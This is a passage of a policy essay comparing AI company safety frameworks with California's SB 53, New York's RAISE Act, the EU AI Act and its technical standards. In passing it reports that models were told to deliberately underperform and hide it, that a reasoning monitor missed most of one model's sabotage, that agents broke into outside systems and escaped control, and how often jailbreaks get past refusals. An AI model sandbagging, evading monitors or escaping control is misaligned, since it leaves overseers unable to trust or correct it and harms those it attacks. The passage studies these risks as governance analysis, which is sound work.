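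The companies state their safety requirements in words such as "sufficiently minimize", "strong argument" and "manageable". The FAA's term "extremely improbable" would be just as vague if the agency had not attached a number to it. OpenAI uses numbers to define severe harm but gives no number for how unlikely that harm must be.

The tests are the most developed part of these frameworks. OpenAI based the "indicative thresholds" for several of its biology tests on human experts' scores, but scoring a model still requires judgment. Astra scored 63 percent on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the indicative threshold of 80 percent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. To be cautious, OpenAI used the higher figure and rated Astra High for biology. The Safety Advisory Group may also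 overrule an indicative threshold after reviewing other evidence. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because the best ones changed too often, and it now relies on an overall argument.

The pass mark for safeguards is the weakest part. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that OpenAI's framework generally set no level of assurance that safeguards had to reach, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's launch illustrates the complaint, because nobody outside the company could say beforehand which test result would have stopped the release. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting past its refusals at least once. The overall protection may still be very good, because OpenAI chose especially hard prompts for that test and an attacker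 would also have to get past the classifiers.

The same problem affects the monitors. The framework requires the case for a model's safeguards to hold up even if the model can undermine them. In one test, OpenAI told its models to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to hide this. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly. It released Astra because other tests had found it better behaved than Sol and because it had other safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI made it by weighing several kinds of evidence rather than by applying a pass mark.

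The consequence of failure can be severe on paper, since a leading company could lose its position if it halted development, but the company itself decides whether to halt. OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer.

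### Feasible, but on whose authority?

Anthropic's claim that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible somewhat weakens the old objection. As Critch expected, a demand is harder to dismiss once someone has met it. A company that now says it cannot screen its models' answers for help with biological weapons has to explain why Anthropic could. OpenAI has likewise shown that a developer can monitor tool-using models throughout training and testing. It estimated that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the runs being monitored, which is a lot but clearly possible.

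These examples show that companies can install the safeguards and stay in business. It is harder to know whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, because such attacks are rare and a year without one is little evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic's experience also suggests a limit to what is feasible, since it dropped its promise when the next set of measures looked too burdensome to adopt alone. OpenAI's main pauses lasted weeks, and neither company has shown that it would hold back a finished model for a year while a competitor sold one.

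The opposing claim is that nobody can enforce a rule if the company bound by it can rewrite it. As a matter of authority, this is correct. Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the time allowed. OpenAI's framework called for a halt until the company had specified a standard, and OpenAI could decide when it had done so. Some of these changes were sensible, and Williams and Freund think companies should keep revising their frameworks while the field is young. But a good reason for a change does not make the rule more binding, because the company also judges whether the reason is good.

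The promises still had some effect. OpenAI gave its own model its most serious rating, paused work that fell short of its new controls, and publicly explained why. Staff who want to delay a release can point to the published text, and if the company ignores it, journalists can ask why. This reputational pressure works best when compliance requires little sacrifice and critics can tell whether the company has complied.

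The frameworks therefore resemble the process standard for meat plants, where each plant also chooses its own limits. But government inspectors can check a plant, whereas a framework by itself gives no outsider the right to check a company. Anthropic partly addresses this by commissioning a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not check whether the models were safe. Anthropic's board can also change the procedures after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

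## Turning company frameworks into law

A company's safety framework is voluntary until a legislature makes it binding. California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find.

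### What California can punish

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers above both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of them must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

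- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escape from the control of the developer or user

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and the risks of using models internally, but the law lets the company choose the approach. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it picks, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

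California's attorney general can sue a large developer for four things:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Releasing a dangerous model is not among the listed violations. Developers with less revenue also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

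### New York and the European Union

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a safety standard, because it would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. In a memorandum, she objected that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act, which she signed on March 27, 2026, follows California's model and drops the prohibition.

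New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act differs from SB 53 mainly in giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules and enforce them.

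Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not define adequate mitigation. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025, adds some detail.

The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A company that signs it must write a framework and study at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger, it must set measurable risk tiers or justify another criterion, leave a safety margin, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also send the Commission's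 AI Office a report on the model.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only such a standard would give them a legal presumption that they comply.

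| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | Much the same | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report incidents |
| Authority | Attorney General for penalties; Office of Emergency Services for reports | Department of Financial Services for rules and oversight; Attorney General for lawsuits | European Commission, through its AI Office |
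| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a major cyberattack | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days under the Code, or 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

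Providers of models that were already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### A company that keeps its promise

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model above every compute threshold. In its framework, the developer promises that outside testers will spend ten days trying to get around the model's safeguards against hacking, and that it will not release the model if they succeed. The testers fail. The developer then releases the model and publishes an accurate account of the tests.

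Four months later, a user finds a way around the safeguards and uses an agent to attack a hospital chain. The agent works without supervision and destroys $1.2 billion worth of data and equipment.

In California, the company must report the attack within 15 days of discovering it, and if it does, it has not violated SB 53. Ten days of testing turned out to be too few, but the law sets no minimum. The company may have wrongly called the model's risk low, but the law protects statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. From January, the result in New York would be much the same, with less time to report, unless the Department of Financial Services has written stricter rules by then.

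The EU's answer is less certain. The Act requires the company to mitigate systemic risk, and testing for ten days as promised does not prove that it did. The Commission could decide that the company's criteria for acceptable risk were too weak. It can also examine the model itself. If the examination raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require further safeguards, and it has the power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can therefore act against the danger without first proving that the company broke a promise.

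A fine is harder to justify, because the Commission must show that the company infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The Code would help the Commission show this, because it says that evaluation teams need adequate time and gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The company's testers had only ten days. The company could reply that the figure is an example, not a minimum, and that its own tests needed less time. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe that would settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

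### The same company, with the test cut short

Now change one fact. To meet its launch date, the company stops the outside test after three days, and everything else stays the same.

In California, the company violates SB 53 as soon as it releases the model without completing the promised test, months before the attack. It would be in violation even if the attack never happened or the other seven days of testing would have found nothing. If the company also reports that it followed its framework, it has probably made a misleading statement, which is a second violation. The two violations could cost it $2 million, or 0.1 percent of its annual revenue.

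New York's law would treat the broken promise much the same way. In the EU, the broken promise would be strong evidence against the company, because the company could no longer cite its framework to show that it had handled the risk properly. The maximum fine would be 3 percent of $2 billion, or $60 million.

The state also has to find out about the shortened test, but SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to inspect an AI developer. The law relies partly on employees to report violations. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

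The company could also have shortened the test lawfully by changing its framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. Or it could have promised only "appropriate testing" from the start, which would have made a violation very hard to prove. A precise framework therefore exposes a developer to more legal risk than a vague one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California still faces.

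SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how unlikely it must be. Suppose one developer's framework accepts a 1 percent chance of such an incident each year, and another's accepts 0.01 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one incident is about 10 percent for the first and 0.1 percent for the second. Both companies can comply with SB 53, whereas in aviation the regulator sets one limit that every manufacturer must meet.

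### Why legislators chose these duties

California had already tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53 based on the recommendations of a working group Newsom had convened. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), his office described the group's approach as "trust, but verify".

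Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues attribute this choice to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but harm may come first if they wait. Duties to publish and report are meant to produce evidence for later laws. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

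Another, simpler reason was that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the act. Critch expected companies to object that new demands were impossible to meet, but a company can't easily say that about a policy it wrote itself. The law also closely resembles the last step of Barnes's plan, in which governments make an existing standard mandatory. But Barnes had hoped to give governments one common standard, while California made each company's own policy binding.

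Even SB 53 met industry opposition. According to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. OpenAI also lobbied against it.

### Will the reports produce the evidence?

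*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best-developed case for duties of this kind. It responds to people who want governments to regulate AI only on strong evidence of harm. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries made the same demand to delay regulation for years. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for it may wait indefinitely. The paper concludes that regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks, and it lists 15 goals for doing so. On this view, a lawmaker can require companies to disclose what they have found without first knowing what a safe model is.

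The 2023 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned that rules, including disclosure requirements, may misfire where experts lack technical consensus. For example, three developers might each report a "low" biological risk after one tested its model with multiple-choice questions, another interviewed experts, and the third watched beginners in a laboratory. A regulator couldn't use those reports to rank the models or determine what a pass mark should be. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the act prescribes no common test.

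The Stanford warning applies less strongly to disclosure than to a mandatory pass mark. A badly chosen pass mark could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one onto it, while a useless report mainly wastes time. But a state that collects useless reports every year still doesn't gain evidence. Casper and his colleagues' argument therefore works best for facts that mean the same thing at every company, such as whether an agent broke into someone else's computers.

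SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

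The aviation industry learns a lot from near misses because they are more common than crashes and often have the same causes. SB 53 leaves out most near misses, which is a serious fault in a law meant to produce evidence. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill instead. Lowering the reporting threshold would be a less drastic fix, and it requires no agreement on what a safe model is.

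The public will also see less than the state does. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents each year. The secrecy is understandable, since a report might describe a flaw that attackers could use, but it will leave outside researchers with little information for turning the incidents into a test. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of their co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

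### The federal government's voluntary approach

President Trump has tried to limit state laws of this kind. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and courts can strike down those that conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

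After Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, a similar provision came up for the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* reports that a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it. In March 2026 the administration proposed a legislative framework, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. In June the president issued an order on sharing models with federal evaluators, but sharing is voluntary.

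Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules if its requirements are at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal requirements instead and then fails to meet them violates California law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become enforceable in California against companies that chose to follow it.

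### California sues OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, several states used laws that are not specific to AI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and California served its own at the end of September. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company.

The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that the company admitted to investigators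 that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has said that the July incident did not affect customer data and that it has since tightened internet access and added monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. If the two counts refer to the same kind of incident, the state learned of more than 50 cases only by investigating. That supports the claim that companies hold evidence the public lacks, but also suggests that an authority may need a subpoena to get it.

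Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could instead count misled customers, for example, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The most important request for safety is probably for court orders to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger.

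*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to make SB 53 stricter. Its proposal would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins, and to improve security throughout development. One expert thought that the costs might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. An inspector could check whether a training run had a monitor much more easily than whether a company had met a general requirement to be safe, though judging the quality of the monitor would be harder.

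On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several new AI bills. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports one of them, AB 1, which he thinks would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The next day, PYMNTS reported on a proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (*California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). An auditor inside the hypothetical company could have seen that the test ended after three days. But if the company had completed all ten days, the auditor would have had no violation to report unless the law also specified how much testing was enough.

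## Writing European technical standards for general-purpose AI

European product law has an established way of settling how much testing is enough. Legislators write a general requirement, such as that toys must be safe, and standards bodies write the technical document that explains how to meet it. The EU is using this method for the AI Act, in what is probably the largest attempt so far to write official technical standards for AI. But the standards being written cover "high-risk AI systems", which have a stated use such as hiring, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write a standard for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated that month.

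### From a request to a legal presumption

Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. So far only one of these standards has been through the whole procedure. It is EN 18286, on quality management, and it took seven steps:

1. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.
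2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, wrote a draft. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.
3. The draft went to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies of 34 countries comment and vote. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) dates the start of the enquiry to October 30, 2025. ("prEN" marks a draft.)
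4. The committee revised the draft, and the national bodies held a formal vote. It closed on June 11, 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
5. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, as they announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
6. The Commission assessed whether the standard accurately reflected the law.
7. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation.

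Once the Official Journal cites a standard, the law presumes that anyone who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. If it shows that it followed a cited standard on data quality, an authority that still objects has to prove that the data don't meet the legal requirements. Without a cited standard, the company has to argue from the general wording of the Act, and it can't know in advance whether the authority will agree.

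The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing, checking and maintaining their products. The company with the hiring program can now get a presumption for how it organizes its work, but not for how accurately the program ranks applicants.

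### One standard in three years

The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, so the Commission revised its request in June and gave them until August. They missed that deadline too. In October 2025 their technical boards agreed on emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in its enquiry would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

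EN 18286 could not use this shortcut because its draft failed the enquiry vote. Too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss objections to its proposed answers to them.

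The other drafts are further behind. The enquiries on risk management (CEN's *prEN 18228*, 2026) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*, 2026) each last two months and end in July 2026. The logging draft was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but went more than 15 months late (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). Accuracy and robustness still shared one draft in February 2026, but the German standards body's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now lists a separate project on accuracy.

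| Subject | Document | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 10 to July 9, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May 15 to July 14, 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Entered enquiry on May 28, 2026 |
| Bias and data quality | prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | In February 2026 the committee planned to send both to the Commission by mid-June, before any enquiry |
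| Accuracy | Planned as EN 18229-4 | Separate project began on August 4, 2026 |

EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would reach citation in March 2027, or somewhat sooner if the draft did well enough to skip the formal vote.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but almost no standards were in place. The EU therefore amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to a recital in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become a heavier burden than legislators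 expected, partly because of delays in preparing standards, setting up national authorities, and establishing arrangements for assessing products.

The postponement gives some support to Critch's view that legislators need a demand to look technically achievable. The duties were already law, and an authority could have enforced them without standards, but legislators were unwilling to apply them while companies had so little guidance on how to comply. Because legislators kept the duties and changed only the dates, the postponement is evidence that missing standards can delay a law, not that they make one impossible.

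### The risk management draft as a rule

The draft on risk management is the most relevant to safety in general. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability of a harm and its severity, much as aviation does. A provider has to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, test the system and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to keep collecting information after the product is on the market. The table compares the draft with the American rule on child-resistant packaging.

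| Part of the rule | Child-resistant packaging | Draft standard on AI risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed household substances and medicines | AI systems of any kind, each considered for its intended purpose |
| Property | Most small children cannot open the package | The remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights is acceptable |
| Test | 200 children, with five minutes before a demonstration and five after it | A test plan for the particular system |
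| Pass mark | At least 85 percent fail to open it before the demonstration, and 80 percent overall | Criteria that the provider sets |
| Consequence of failing | The seller may not use the package for the listed substance | No presumption from this standard, so the provider must show compliance in another way |

The draft's section on scope makes the gap in the fourth row explicit. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could accept very different rates of wrongful rejection in a hiring program and both follow the standard. An inspector could check that each company had criteria, evidence for them and test results that met them, but couldn't use this document to decide that one company's criteria were too lax.

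Leaving the level of acceptable risk open makes sense, because one number could hardly suit a hiring program, a system that helps control a power grid and one that the police use. The draft borrows some definitions from the international risk management standard for medical devices, which also leaves acceptable risk to the manufacturer. Narrower medical standards add limits for particular devices, such as how much electric current may leak into a patient. AI standards could develop in the same way, with a general standard on risk management followed by others that set numerical limits for hiring programs or for systems that read X-rays.

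A general-purpose model is harder to fit into this arrangement because the draft defines its main terms by the system's intended purpose. Performance is the ability to achieve that purpose, and misuse is use outside it. The provider must consider misuse it can reasonably foresee. Testing in real-world conditions means testing for the intended purpose in the intended setting.

A tester can fill in these definitions for the hiring program. Its purpose is to rank applicants for a certain kind of job, its performance is how well the ranking predicts something the employer has specified, and foreseeable misuse might include ranking employees for promotion. The developer of a general-purpose model could state its purpose as "helping people with tasks on a computer". Breaking into a network would then arguably be part of that purpose, as when a security company tests its own defenses. The developer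 could instead list thousands of purposes, but users would still find others.

EU legislators recently wrote one rule that depends less on intended purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any other system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that can be achieved without significant technical modification. An inspector can test an image generator by trying to make it produce such an image. The rule specifies one harmful output, as Russell's proposed prohibitions did, so it doesn't require a general definition of safety. It still has no numerical pass mark, and someone has to decide when safeguards that usually work are adequate.

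### Delays that any large standard would meet

Much of the delay is unrelated to whether anyone can define safe AI. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal on July 12, 2024. The committee then had about nine months to match its drafts to the final text before the first deadline.

The committee also had to write more of the material itself than it might have hoped. An international standard for managing AI in organizations, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission considered its goals and definitions different from what the Act required. The committee also declined to write the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies, because of what ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) calls the specific European context. European law, for example,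 treats discrimination by a hiring program as a risk to fundamental rights, while a company may think of risk mainly as financial loss.

Consensus takes time as well. In spring 2025, JTC 21 had 195 members and observers eligible to answer a survey. They included people from industry, universities, consumer groups and trade unions, who can reasonably disagree about how much paperwork a small company should have to produce. One EU program for experts on all kinds of digital standards has paid more than €7 million to over 900 people, or roughly €7,800 each. That may cover travel and some working time, but not long stretches of full-time work on standards.

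Attempts to speed up the work have also drawn objections. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the emergency measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The drafts are confidential while the committee works on them, so outsiders have little chance to notice a bad compromise early. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, published a request for the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

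### Delays that support the objection

Three other difficulties come from the technology. Testers lack settled methods for much of what they want to measure. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's standards authorities, reports that ISO/IEC 42119, an international series on testing AI, was still under development in July 2026. Testers can often manage the problem for a program with one task by comparing its answers with correct ones. For a general-purpose model, nobody can yet show that good behavior in a test will continue in use, which supports the third premise of the old argument.

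A general-purpose model also has no fixed intended use, which supports the second premise, that nobody can say precisely what safety means for it. Even with more time, members and money, a committee could still lack an agreed purpose to judge the model against.

The third difficulty is that standards take a long time to produce, while models improve quickly. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from the start of its enquiry to citation. If a committee had adopted as its test the British institute's small network, which a model first took over in April 2026, the test would have been too easy for the most capable models by December. The risk management draft adds to the problem by defining the "state of the art" as generally accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage. This definition suits most products, but many of the best safety tests for frontier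 models are still experimental.

Standards already cover other fast-changing subjects, such as cybersecurity. A committee can write a lasting document if it standardizes the method and lets another body update the tasks. The speed of change is therefore weaker support for the objection than the lack of a valid test or a fixed purpose.

EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its work, so the committee didn't need a valid test of a model's behavior or a pass mark for one. The standard still failed to win approval in its enquiry and reached the Official Journal 18 months after the original deadline. Procedure alone can evidently delay an AI standard by that long, so the lateness of the whole set of standards is poor evidence that researchers lack a definition of safety.

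The work on accuracy gives slightly more support to the technical explanation, because accuracy is closer to a performance test than quality management is, and work on it is much further behind. But the committee reorganized that group of drafts in 2026, so the separate project's August start date may partly reflect administrative changes, with earlier work carried over.

### Holding back on general-purpose models

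The AI Act allows a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and a developer that followed one would get the same kind of presumption of conformity as the provider of a high-risk system. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was delaying such standards to test the existing Code of Practice first. The European Parliament's timeline confirms that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026 and was directing developers to the Code instead. The Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk systems.

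The Commission has never asked the committee to write a safety standard for general-purpose AI, so the EU is not an example of trying and failing to write one. The Commission may be cautious because it doesn't know what to ask for, which would fit the objection. But the committee may also have a full workload already, and the Commission may reasonably want to learn from experience before giving legal force to particular tests. A bad standard could do more damage than a bad code, because authorities would have to overcome a legal presumption before acting against a company that followed the standard.

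Waiting for a standard leaves it unclear what the law requires. The Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but it still has to judge each company's precautions without an agreed technical standard. In the case of the developer whose ten days of testing proved too few, a harmonised standard might have settled whether that was enough.

The Commission has meanwhile published guidance on parts of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four jobs: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. An inspector could use the checklist to assess whether a company had assigned each job and given the people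 doing it enough staff, money and computing power. The guidance does not specify how dangerous a model may be.

The high-risk standards will affect general-purpose models indirectly. If a company builds a hiring program on another developer's model, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The model's developer may therefore have to help show that the model ranks job applicants acceptably, but neither company has to show that it is safe when someone asks it to write malicious software.

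ISO and IEC, which write worldwide standards, have begun work that is closer to the missing document. By February 2026 they had approved a new project on large language models, ISO/IEC 26200. According to ETUC's newsletter from that month, it is to define testing methods, performance criteria, ways to reduce bias, risk management and security considerations, for uses from health care to public services. At that stage it was still a plan, with no requirements that a tester could apply. A more advanced draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers how to evaluate systems that process language. But it measures the quality of a system's results, so a model that wrote effective attack software could score very well.

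A first standard for general-purpose models could still be useful without a pass mark. It could require testers to disable safeguards when they measure a dangerous capability, report the computing budget and number of attempts, publish how often the model showed signs of detecting a test, and do enough runs to support their conclusion. A regulator could then compare reports from different companies, which California's law does not ensure. A later edition could add a pass mark if researchers found good reasons for one.

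Even this would take a while under the existing procedure. The first citation came 41 months after the Commission's first request. If the Commission requested a standard on general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process took as long, it would cite that standard in the Official Journal in June 2030. The committee might be quicker now that it has experience and the Act has a final text, but the subject would be harder.

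## Liability after harm instead of a standard beforehand

A government that cannot write a safety standard could let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm their models cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued in detail for this approach to AI. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he said the approach's key advantage was that the government need not know which steps make a system safe. Developers would have to work that out to avoid liability.

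Liability after harm avoids much of the objection, since a court can establish that a hospital lost its records without knowing what a safe model is. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only if the developer could pay the damages and someone would survive to sue.

### Shavell's four considerations

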